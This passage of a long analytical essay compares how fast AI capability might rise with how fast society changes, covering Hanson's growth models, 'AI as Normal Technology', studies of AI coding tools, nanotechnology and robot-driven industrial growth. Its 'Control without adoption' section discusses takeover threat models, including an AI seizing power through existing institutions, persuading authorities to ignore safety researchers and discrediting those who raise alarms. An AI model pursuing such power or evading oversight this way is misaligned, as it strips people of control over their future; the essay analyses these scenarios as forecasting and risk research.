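Here *A* is the total return on the worst funded project, including benefits to people who did not invest in it. People discount the future at a rate *p*, about 3 per cent a year, and the population grows at a rate *n*, then about 1.4 per cent. Investors keep a share *i* of a project's return, and Hanson set *i* at 50 per cent "somewhat arbitrarily". A share *s* of the world's capital goes into making more capital. Consumption per person then grows at *s* × *A* − *n*.

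For 1995 Hanson estimated *s* at 34 per cent, which gives a return of 10 per cent and growth of 2 per cent a year. If *s* rose to 45 per cent, the return would be 32 per cent and growth 13 per cent. At 49 per cent, growth would be 77 per cent a year, but only if technology offered enough investments returning at least 160 per cent. Growth becomes explosive as *s* approaches *i*. Hanson estimated that the ratio of *s* to *i* had risen from 13 per cent in 1750 to 68 per cent in 1995. He based his forecast of a century and a half on that trend, which would bring the ratio close to 100 per cent around 2150. The forecast relies on a growth figure for 1750 that he called very crude, and it assumes that people in 2150 will save for much the same reasons as people in 1995.

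Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson used the same reasoning about bottlenecks to argue that machines able to do most mental work as well as people might escape them. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each only a small part of rich economies. Even radical nanotechnology, he argued, would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of American output. But about two-thirds of income went directly to wages, so machines that could do mental work would relieve a shortage that affects nearly everything.

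Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then speed up. A factory can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise a human one. The cost of computing has fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of workers would start to fall at that rate too. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on improving computers. He stressed that none of this depends on how fast machine intelligence rises. His preferred route was to copy human brains into computers, which would produce minds no cleverer than the originals. Someone could therefore reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still expect society to change very fast.

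His evidence that such a change is possible came from history. He estimated how long humanity, or its economy, took to double in each era:

| Era | Doubling time | Speedup over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

Hanson wrote that if another switch of this kind came, the world economy would double in between a week and a month. His own figures suggest a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). Either would still be extraordinary, but two earlier transitions are little evidence for predicting a third, and Hanson admitted that the older one is more speculative.

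Some items on the 1998 list remain in the 2008 forecast, since an economy of machine workers would still need land, energy and permission to build. Hanson expected fast machine minds to take over positions of authority, and slow human committees and regulators to matter less. The forecast depends heavily on that prediction, because if the committees kept their powers, plentiful machine labour would leave more applications waiting for their approval.

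### Whether AI is a normal technology

The best-known recent case for a slow social transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. According to UMass Amherst's notice for one of Narayanan's talks, *AI as Normal Technology with Arvind Narayanan*, they expect even transformative effects of advanced AI to unfold slowly, because progress in AI methods, progress in applications and adoption are separate processes.

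In slides on the argument, Narayanan divides the route into four stages. The large language model is a new method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. In the last stage, adaptation, people change what they do because of the technology, and Narayanan suggests "extreme personalization" of software as an example. Narayanan also argues that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. A review in the law journal Jotwell applies the scheme to lawyers. A new language model is an invention, a better research tool made with it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

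Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also explains why the gap is widest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool that the hospital software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions came after the doctor had acted. Finding out how much that mattered required studying the tool in use, and such studies take time however clever the tool's designer is.

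In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish instant access from integration in response to the objection that people adopted chatbots within months. A lawyer can open a chatbot on the day of its release and still take years to change how she prepares a case. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because almost any amount of early use could count as "not yet integrated".

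*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first. It objects to inferring from this that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and from that continuity that AI is normal. The objection is fair, because the AI tools adopted in 2025 needed a person to check their work, and a system that didn't need one might spread quite differently. But the reply does not by itself show that later adoption would be fast. Hospitals, for example, could still be slow to adopt AI even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about what kind of technology it is.

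Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from much higher expectations of AI but uses many of the same limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what else it would need. He listed five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide at their own pace, and an experiment on animals takes as long as the animals take to respond.
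- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, and more intelligence would not replace measurements that nobody has made.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a much better mind might manage only slightly longer.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and fear can hold back a technology that works.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

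Amodei expected all five to limit intelligence severely at first, but he expected AI to get around many of them over time. Clinical trials, one of his examples, are slow partly because many drugs barely work and regulators need a lot of evidence to detect a small benefit. As a rough statistical rule, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients, so designing better drugs could shorten trials without relaxing the standard of proof. Some waiting would remain, because measuring five-year survival takes five years. Overall, Amodei estimated that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Even that pace would be much slower than a hard takeoff.

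By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei was more worried about how little time the limits on AI's social effects would provide. He agreed that slow diffusion was real and that some businesses would take years to adopt AI. He therefore gave a range of one to five years for AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs, though he suspected that very powerful AI would arrive sooner than that. But he thought slow diffusion would only delay the disruption. Companies were adopting AI faster than earlier technologies, and if established companies hesitated, start-ups could help them adopt it or take their customers. He still distinguished AI's capability from its social effects, but he was less confident that the effects would lag far behind.

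The start-up argument works well for accountancy or advertising, where a new firm needs little more than computers and customers, but it is weaker for a railway or a hospital, which needs land, licences and years of construction. Competition between countries might loosen some licensing rules, because a neighbour growing by 20 per cent a year would put pressure on a government to copy it, but one country would have to go first. AI that gained control of machinery, or had nanotechnology, might avoid much of the chain between superhuman ability and social change.

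### Where the gains went in software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI is unusually good at programming and computers record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what each did over the following months.

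They looked at three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. Supervised agents write and edit whole files while a developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return the finished changes. The table gives the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for the two generations with complete figures. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

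| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With all three generations combined, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which could not publish a release themselves and whose effect on releases the researchers did not estimate. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent. On this fairer comparison, the number of releases published still grew much less than the amount of software written.

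Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The model best fits the autocomplete figures with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25, which makes code and human effort strong complements. Under this fitted model, if AI helped only with writing code, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Supervised agents raised releases by more than that, presumably because they also help with later stages. The researchers treat their model as suggestive. It holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas real developers who spend less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it.

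More releases did not bring more use either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have limited attention for new ones, but the study could not establish which. It also excluded most of the software that companies write for their own use, and developers chose when to adopt the tools.

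*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company over 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

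Very little changed when the target was announced. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues put the gain at about 1.5 times after allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month, though other methods gave smaller estimates. The gain was 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022 and only 12 per cent in older ones, where it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Old code seems to have slowed these programmers in somewhat the same way that old buildings slowed factory owners, although the newer collections also used more modern technology.

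The two studies suggest different reasons for the delay. The study by He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers accumulated experience, which would mean the delay is partly due to learning. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its first three weeks. Their gains levelled off and then jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the earlier models' capability had been limiting them. He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations in their data, because new models arrived while developers were using AI more. If learning is the main cause, people would still need months to adjust to a sudden superhuman model, but much of that delay could disappear on the day of release if the main cause is model capability.

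The company's main bottleneck was review. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by giving much of the job to AI. The share of pull requests with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Reviews with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

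This is direct evidence that AI can help clear a bottleneck that AI created, and can do so within months. The relief was incomplete, because pull requests labelled as AI-written still took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging. The company also had generous AI budgets, many new projects and full authority over its own review rules, a combination that hospitals and builders usually lack. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues could rule out a sudden collapse in quality. They could not rule out a slower decline, because that measure misses many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain.

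## When a fast jump in capability would change the world at once

Hospitals, factories and software firms are slow to change partly because other people control what a new machine needs, and those people act at their own pace. Some writers who expected superhuman AI to transform the world within days or months argued that it would not have to wait for other people. It might build its own equipment very fast, or take control of events without persuading most people to use it. There might also be so many copies of it that the limits on one clever individual would no longer matter. These arguments are independent of one another, and they lead to different kinds of change.

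### Assemblers

In a September 1998 message that Hanson included in his selection of posts from the discussion, Yudkowsky estimated that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first transhuman AI. He relied on Drexler's word that very fast construction was possible, and offered to reassure Drexler in return if Drexler ever worried that nobody could program such fast computers. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who understood enough fields to work out the whole curve, but the experts in each seemed to think that their own field would not fail.

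This is weak support for a forecast. If the AI and the nanotechnology each have an even chance of working, and the two are independent, the chance that both work is only one in four. Neither man's confidence applies to the step in between, where a program that exists only on a computer must get somebody to build the first assembler. Yudkowsky may have partly seen the problem. On the same day, he posted a mock-biblical history of the debate in which many had "an amateur grasp of the others' fields" but trusted their own above all.

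The one-hour figure is hard to defend even with assemblers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds. One replicator would become about a dozen in the first hour, all too small to see, and more than 68 billion in ten hours. To change the world in an hour, the AI would need to start with a large stock of assemblers. Drexler's figures make days or weeks more plausible.

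Bostrom treated the link between the two technologies more carefully in his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate. He thought it an open question whether superintelligence or mature nanotechnology would come first, and expected either to lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would provide computers more powerful than a brain, and with those, he guessed, people might create superintelligence in as little as a few years. He also considered each technology without the other:

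- If there were nanotechnology but no superintelligence, progress would be very fast by the standards of 1998, but he didn't think there would be a singularity. People would still face huge problems in designing complex machines and medical instruments, and it would presumably take several years before nanotechnology made most things.
- If there were superintelligence but no nanotechnology, there might still be a singularity. Nothing would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but important features of the world could be radically different in a very short time.

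The first conditional is convincing, because a machine that can build almost anything is of little use without a design. The second depends on an unusual idea of what counts as the world. Bostrom found it especially plausible if subjective experiences and intelligent processing are among the world's important features. On that view, a data centre full of superhuman minds is already a radical change, even if nobody outside notices. This definition removes the gap between the speed of capability gains and the speed of social change, but it doesn't make the medicines and power stations of the fast-jump world arrive any sooner.

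Nobody has yet shown that Drexler's assemblers are possible. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that a robot's fingers would be too fat to work among single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Since that dispute, according to *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on a cryonics blog, people have often dismissed the proposals as chemically implausible. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006. Drexler calls its recommendations favourable in a later essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, but the committee also concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast such manufacturing would run, which is the number that matters most for forecasting the speed of social change. An older Open Philanthropy assessment found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible and little explicit academic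 attention to it.

Laboratories have since made some progress. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports that researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can work on single atoms, to put pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface, arrange them in patterns and join them into chains. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), describes molecular tools that can remove material as well as add it. These results are good evidence against the strongest version of Smalley's objection, because the tools made chemical bonds where the researchers wanted them.

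They are much weaker evidence about speed. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a million tips that each placed a million atoms a second would need about 1,600 years to build one gram. Drexler's scheme therefore needs machines that make more machines. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) sketches a route from laboratory-sized instruments to microscopic assemblers, then to smaller ones, and eventually to huge numbers working in parallel. Engineers would first have to overcome significant problems of power and control. A superintelligence might solve the design problems in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build and test each generation of machines before it could make the next. If there were four generations and each took three months, the process would take a year.

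### Robots in place of assemblers

Today, people who argue for very fast construction tend to begin with robots. Since 2025, researchers at Forethought have written about an "industrial explosion", in which AI expands physical industry without waiting for more human workers. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human labour, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally atomically precise manufacturing arrives. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the natural resources that might limit it.

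Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more cautious argument that assumes AI can do human work at a competitive cost, but assumes no superintelligence or new technology. Building many more factories today would achieve little, because no workers would be available to staff them, and Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could make their own workers, their owners could put most of the output into further growth.

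Binder estimated how fast this economy could grow, using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and what equipment they held. He found that full automation would let physical output double roughly every year with 2017 methods, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Suppose a set of robots, mines and factories can make a second set in one year. If the owners reinvest everything, they have two sets after one year and four after two. If half the output goes to consumers, they have one and a half sets after a year, and doubling takes about 20 months.

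Binder also answers the bottleneck argument, which holds that one slow step limits the whole process. People freed from other work could do the jobs that machines can't. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works for tasks that most people can learn, but not for tasks like issuing a building permit, which only one office may have the authority to do. Binder expects competition to deal with that problem, because a state that blocked the robots would lose factories to its neighbors.

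Even on his account the explosion starts slowly. There are few robots today and not enough machine tools to make many more, so total output takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) supports this slow start. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes at least six months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Each humanoid also needs reducers, precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the current supply would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand shot up at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière thought production of 5 to 10 million a year was plausible by the end of 2030. Ten million robots working day and night would work about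 as many hours as 40 million people, only about 1 per cent of the world's workforce.

Those figures could be too low for a world with superhuman AI, because Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary people would run the expansion and mostly left out robots that build robots. But the first superhuman system would still start with the factories that already existed, and it might find robots difficult to improve. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that progress in robotics "isn't just an intelligence problem", and that predictions of a rapid advance rarely specify what the AI would have to solve.

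Robots could transform society within several years, far faster than electrification did. People living through it might well call it sudden, but it would be much slower than a hard takeoff by any of Vinge's definitions.

### Control without adoption

An AI, or the people who own it, might determine the future without rebuilding much of the world. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the lead this would require a **decisive strategic advantage**. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long account of Davidson's 2023 model, quotes his definition of this as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

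Bostrom thought that a faster takeoff made such an advantage more likely. If the second-best laboratory is six months behind the leader and the transition from human-level to superhuman AI takes a week, the leader finishes long before its rival begins. If the transition takes ten years instead, the rival is close behind for nearly all of it, and each has time to copy or sabotage the other.

Industrial growth could produce a similar lead over a longer period. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. At that rate, a country with a quarter of the world's output would produce more than all the others combined after about nineteen months, if the others didn't grow.

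In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that control could pass to AI before the economy showed any sign of it. Other writers had been using the growth of world output to judge how fast a takeoff was. Kokotajlo cared more about what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. His argument has three steps:

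1. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI.
2. They may require different capabilities, and each effect may follow its cause after a different delay.
3. So anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the capabilities and the delays are closely related.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons why the point of no return might come before AI speeds up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, but a political faction might need only one very clever AI adviser, even at a million dollars a day. New products also need testing and factories, while power can change hands quickly, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. An AI that wanted power might not need an army either. If it persuaded the authorities to ignore the researchers who were calling for more safeguards, its chances would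 improve with time.

In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, so growth rises gradually after the outcome is settled. In another, the world has years of warning from weaker systems, but robots and self-driving cars are still spreading when an AI wins control. By the time those inventions affect output, far better ones exist, and annual growth goes from 3 per cent to 300 per cent with no period of 30 per cent growth in between.

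Kokotajlo also pointed out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, though growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that things were already "blowing up" by 1700. By the commenter's figures, world population growth had doubled to 0.18 per cent a year by then, and it averaged 0.41 per cent over the next 120 years. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought that most of his argument still held. He had claimed only that economic growth is an unreliable sign of when control changes hands, not that control must change hands before growth speeds up.

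Rivals are an obstacle to a takeover. In his comment for the 1998 debate, Sandberg listed what an owner would need to dominate everyone with a new technology. Nobody else could have any way to stop the technology, even by hiding. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent others from developing anything similar, able to detect them if they tried, and willing to risk desperate counterattacks. The United States did not meet these conditions with nuclear weapons, since it could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg expected superintelligence to have plenty of competitors and early prototypes too. This is a good reason to doubt a takeover if capability climbs slowly, but a weaker one if the leader needs only a week.

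An AI would also depend on people at first to supply its electricity and replace its broken chips. Vinge's answer to Benford, that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure, ignores this period. Kokotajlo's answer is better, because his AI gets its way through existing institutions, much as Cortés relied on thousands of Indigenous allies. This kind of power is fragile, though, since allies can change their minds and a government that controls the electricity supply can cut it off. As the physicist Michael Nielsen remarked in the 1998 debate, "Feynman never ran for President", and not every superintelligence would seek power either.

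People might also detect the attempt by noticing missing money or computers running work that nobody had ordered, though economic statistics would give little warning. Such signs help only if the people who see them can convince someone with the authority to act. In Kokotajlo's example, the AI doesn't need to hide because it wins by making the people who raise the alarm look paranoid. Officials could see the evidence and still argue about what it meant.

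If a takeover succeeded, power would change hands very quickly, but daily life might stay the same for nearly everyone for some time after Kokotajlo's point of no return. How quickly it then changed would depend on what the new rulers wanted and how fast they could build it.

### Many copies at once

More argued that a few superintelligences would change little, but there might be many. He accepted that millions of very fast human-level minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", though he still expected no radical break. Many people who now expect rapid change think there would be millions almost immediately, because anyone with enough chips can copy a program.

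*Takeoff speeds report* has figures that show how a fast jump in capability could change the world at once. Chips that performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second rented for a dollar an hour. A common but very uncertain estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵, so matching a brain would take ten chips and cost $10 an hour. If human-level AI were about that efficient, a laboratory with a million chips could run 100,000 copies as soon as it finished the first one. Running all day, every day, they would do the work of more than 400,000 full-time staff.

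80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that the number of digital researchers could then grow without new chips, because better algorithms would let the same hardware support more of them. How long their number could keep doubling depends on the returns to research, which are uncertain and also determine whether capability keeps accelerating.

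Running many copies of an AI would relieve a shortage of thinkers, but not other shortages. In the growth model used in *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited amount of thinking raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same. That is still as much as the world economy would grow in about 47 years at 3 per cent a year. To raise output further, the copies would have to invent better technology or get more machines built. Even the fourfold gain would take time, because firms would have to find work for all the copies.

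More thinking or machinery would do little to relieve some shortages. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* argues that the biggest obstacles to productivity in some of the largest parts of the economy are regulatory, legal and social. As a teenager, Dourado watched a clip of a surfer over a dial-up modem, at about one frame a second, and wrongly decided that online video would never work. He thinks he would have been right to predict that it would contribute nothing meaningful to economic growth. Similarly, a million AI lawyers could file far more cases, but there would be no more judges to hear them.

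The first superhuman systems might also be too expensive to run in large numbers. At Kokotajlo's price of $10,000 an hour per copy, a billion dollars a year would keep only eleven copies running. More's argument would then hold until the price fell. A takeover might still succeed, because one copy is enough in Kokotajlo's scenario.

### The four combinations

The grid gives an example of each combination of capability speed and social speed.

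| | Society changes fast | Society changes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises fast** | Yudkowsky in 1998: nanotechnology transforms the world within a year of the first transhuman AI | More in 1998, supposing a sudden leap: money, cooperation and slow organisations hold back its effects |
| **Capability rises slowly** | Binder: robots run by human-level AI double industrial output about once a year, without superintelligence | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI improves and spreads gradually, as electricity did |

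Kokotajlo's expensive AI is hard to place in the grid. It belongs with More's example if we look at the economy, but the people in that world have already lost control of their future, which the grid has no column for.

In Binder's example, society changes greatly before any superhuman system exists, so the delay before social change has to be measured from human-level AI instead of superintelligence. In the slow-climb world, human-level AI arrived in 2040 and superhuman AI in 2050. If physical output doubled in the first four years, again in the next two, and then every year, by 2050 it would be 64 times its 2040 level. Binder doubts that technology would stay the same for that long, because after a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would invent better ways to produce things.

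A slow rise in capability could therefore speed up the later effects of superintelligence. If a superhuman system arrived in 2050, robots, power stations and automated factories would already be running, which would meet More's condition for rapid physical change. If a system became superhuman in a week, with robot production at its 2025 level, it would have about 16,000 new humanoids a year to work with.

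## Why the two speeds were treated as one

Some writers who predicted fast social change after a fast jump in capability knew that they were making two predictions. Yudkowsky said that his estimate of one hour to one year depended on nanotechnology. If Drexler had told him that assemblers were impossible, he could have changed his estimate for social change and kept his estimate for machine intelligence. Bostrom specified which predictions would fail without nanotechnology, such as the conversion of the Earth into a computer within days. Both men used an extra premise to infer the speed of social change from the speed of the jump in capability, and their critics could attack that premise.

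Other writers went straight from describing a change in machines to describing a change in the world. Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer who took part in the 1998 debate, called the Singularity "the Spike" and wrote a book about it. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, a human-level machine takes charge of its own development, its storage, connections and speed double every eighteen months or much faster, and a superhuman machine follows almost immediately by historical standards. At eighteen months per doubling, a thousandfold gain would take fifteen years. A few lines later, Broderick asks what happens a little after the Spike and repeats Vinge's joke that you might look west and see a mountain range you don't remember being there. The doublings account only for the machine's improvement, and Broderick doesn't explain how it would build a mountain range.

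A writer who left out a premise was not necessarily confused. Most people on the Extropians list expected nanotechnology, and few would have bothered to mention it each time they discussed superintelligence. But a reader who did not share that expectation would see only the conclusion, that a superhuman machine transforms the world at once. Vinge is a mixed case, since he had parts of an argument for fast social change but treated the two intervals as one again when he replied to More.

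### Several claims under one name

Bostrom began his comment for the 1998 debate by complaining that different authors used "the singularity" for different things, and that sometimes the same author did. He separated three claims:

- **Verticality:** at some point, technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

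Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three, but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition of the singularity. If progress became vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict a good deal about what came next, either there would have been no singularity or there would have been one that Vinge described wrongly. Bostrom called the choice between these a purely verbal question, but wanted it answered so that people would stop talking past one another.

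Vinge replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. On this account, the superhuman mind is essential, and fast progress is a further prediction that might fail. He was less careful in his 1993 essay, where he described an exponential runaway and all the previous rules being thrown away, then wrote that it was fair to call "this event" a singularity. The name covered both the runaway and its effects on human life, so readers had no separate word for either.

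None of Bostrom's three claims is about the speed of social change. Verticality comes closest, but it concerns technological development, which can mean either inventing things or putting them to use. In the fast-jump world, the system has designed new medicines and power stations by the summer of 2040. Progress would look vertical to anyone counting designs, even though the number of patients treated had hardly changed.

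Anders Sandberg had made a different list of meanings for "singularity", which Broderick reported in his own comment. In the Transcension, people become something more than human, by augmentation or by copying their minds into computers. The Inflexion Point is where the S-shaped curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which the future is too strange for us to predict or understand. The second meaning refers to the start of a slowdown, whereas Vinge's readers usually had the opposite in mind.

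Sandberg's later survey of mathematical models used a longer list of nine types of singularity, and many of the models belonged to two or three types at once. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky described three schools of thought, which emphasised accelerating change, the limits of prediction and the intelligence explosion. He wrote that the schools' modest core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, nobody can use a smooth curve to predict when future inventions will arrive if the future beyond some point on that curve is completely unpredictable.

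The claims were easy to mix up partly because their modest forms fit together, so a person could move from one to another in conversation without noticing. Yudkowsky himself makes such a move in his strong claim for the intelligence explosion. He begins with a mind whose improvements trigger further improvements, and concludes that technological progress drops "into the characteristic timescale of transistors". The mind may well think at that speed, but technological progress also includes slower work, such as running drug trials and building bridges.

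People on the list also disagreed about what "singularity" had originally meant. In July 2001 Harvey Newstrom recalled that it had once applied to any growth curve that became almost vertical, whether the cause was self-modifying AI, runaway nanotechnology, the collapse of the universe or "the advent of a true religion". He wasn't sure his memory was right and asked whether anyone else remembered this. Zero Powers (2001), in *What is the singularity?*, was fairly sure that Vinge had meant the point beyond which prediction is impossible. Newstrom's definition is about speed and Powers's is about knowledge, and both leave open what has to change quickly.

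Yudkowsky had a reason for not worrying about differing definitions of the Singularity. When Hanson complained in 1998 that the Singularity was becoming all things to all people, Yudkowsky answered that he thought of Vinge as the person who noticed the Singularity, not the person who invented it. Hanson was asking about Vinge's concept, while Yudkowsky said he was asking about "Earth's Singularity". If the Singularity is a real event, like an approaching comet, people can define it differently and still be talking about the same thing. But this comparison assumes a single event, and whether superintelligence and rapid social change would come as one event was part of what they were arguing about.

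Some later writers gave up on the word "singularity". Muehlhauser and a colleague (2012) opened a chapter on machine intelligence by listing what they were not claiming, because people associated the word with several ideas that the two did not intend to defend. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people had grouped under that name.

Unpredictability did more damage than the other meanings because it discouraged people from asking about social speed. If nothing can be known about the world after superintelligence, there is no point in asking how long a hospital would take to change its routines. Sandberg complained that many discussions ended with somebody saying that we cannot predict anything about a post-singularity world. Michael Nielsen noticed a related assumption that anything the laws of physics allow will become possible "at that point". He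 objected that we do not know very well what those laws allow. Even if we did, knowing that something is possible would not tell us when it will happen. A bridge across the Bering Strait may be possible today, but it would take years to build.

In one post, Finney gave a good answer to people who thought prediction was hopeless, who often said that we would understand posthumans about as well as insects understand us. He pointed out that insects do quite well at the predictions they need to make. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal that might catch it and flies away, which is usually the right decision. Similarly, people might predict some of what a superintelligence would do without being able to follow its thoughts. Questions about the speed of social change are often of this simpler kind, because many of them involve money, concrete and human beings, which we already know something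 about.

### One line on a graph

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, drew a chart of the Singularity out of keyboard characters. The horizontal axis shows time, measured from the observer's present, and the vertical axis shows "advancement". A curve climbs past levels marked animal, human and superhuman towards a vertical line labelled "singularity". Lorrey wanted to show that the Singularity would always be in the future, because as people's intelligence rose, they would see further up the curve and go on calling themselves human.

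Lorrey knew that people do not all advance together. Under the chart he wrote that every nation would contain many civilisations that could not understand one another, and that people who fell too many software versions behind would find their careers obsolete. But the chart plots all advancement on one axis, whether it is a new chip or a reformed court, so a reader cannot tell from the curve which has happened.

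Putting machine ability and social change on a single axis can hide how different two worlds are. Suppose we score machine ability from 0 at human level to 100 at superhuman level, score social change from 0 to 100 as well, and define "progress" as the average of the two. On 8 March 2040 the fast-jump world scores 100 for ability and almost 0 for social change, so its progress is about 50. If the slow-climb world scores 50 for both in the middle of its transition, its progress is also 50. The graph shows the two worlds at about the same height, even though nearly everybody in the fast-jump world is still living as before and whole professions have shrunk in the slow-climb world.

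Other writers made the same simplification in words. Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge's idea and publicly announced the finished debate in November 1998, asked whether "the development of the world" would reach infinite speed around 2030 or merely become too fast for people to comprehend. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) wrote that technological progress seemed to be growing exponentially and that scientific knowledge was doubling every ten to twenty years. But knowledge is one input to technology, and technology is one input to how people live, so doubling knowledge need not double either of the others.

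Chislenko was more sceptical in his own comment. He observed that people had plotted population until it slowed down, then energy use until that slowed down, then expansion into space, and had now turned to computers. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for an explosion in whatever they were plotting. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Vinge agreed in general, but thought computing deserved special attention because it might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. That is a good reason to plot computing power, but it doesn't justify labelling the axis "advancement".

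Mathematical models can invite the same mistake even when their authors define the terms properly. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled what would happen after machines became roughly as good as people at computer science. In the notation of Sandberg's survey,

d*C*/d*t* = *Rx*, and d(log *x*)/d*t* = *AC*

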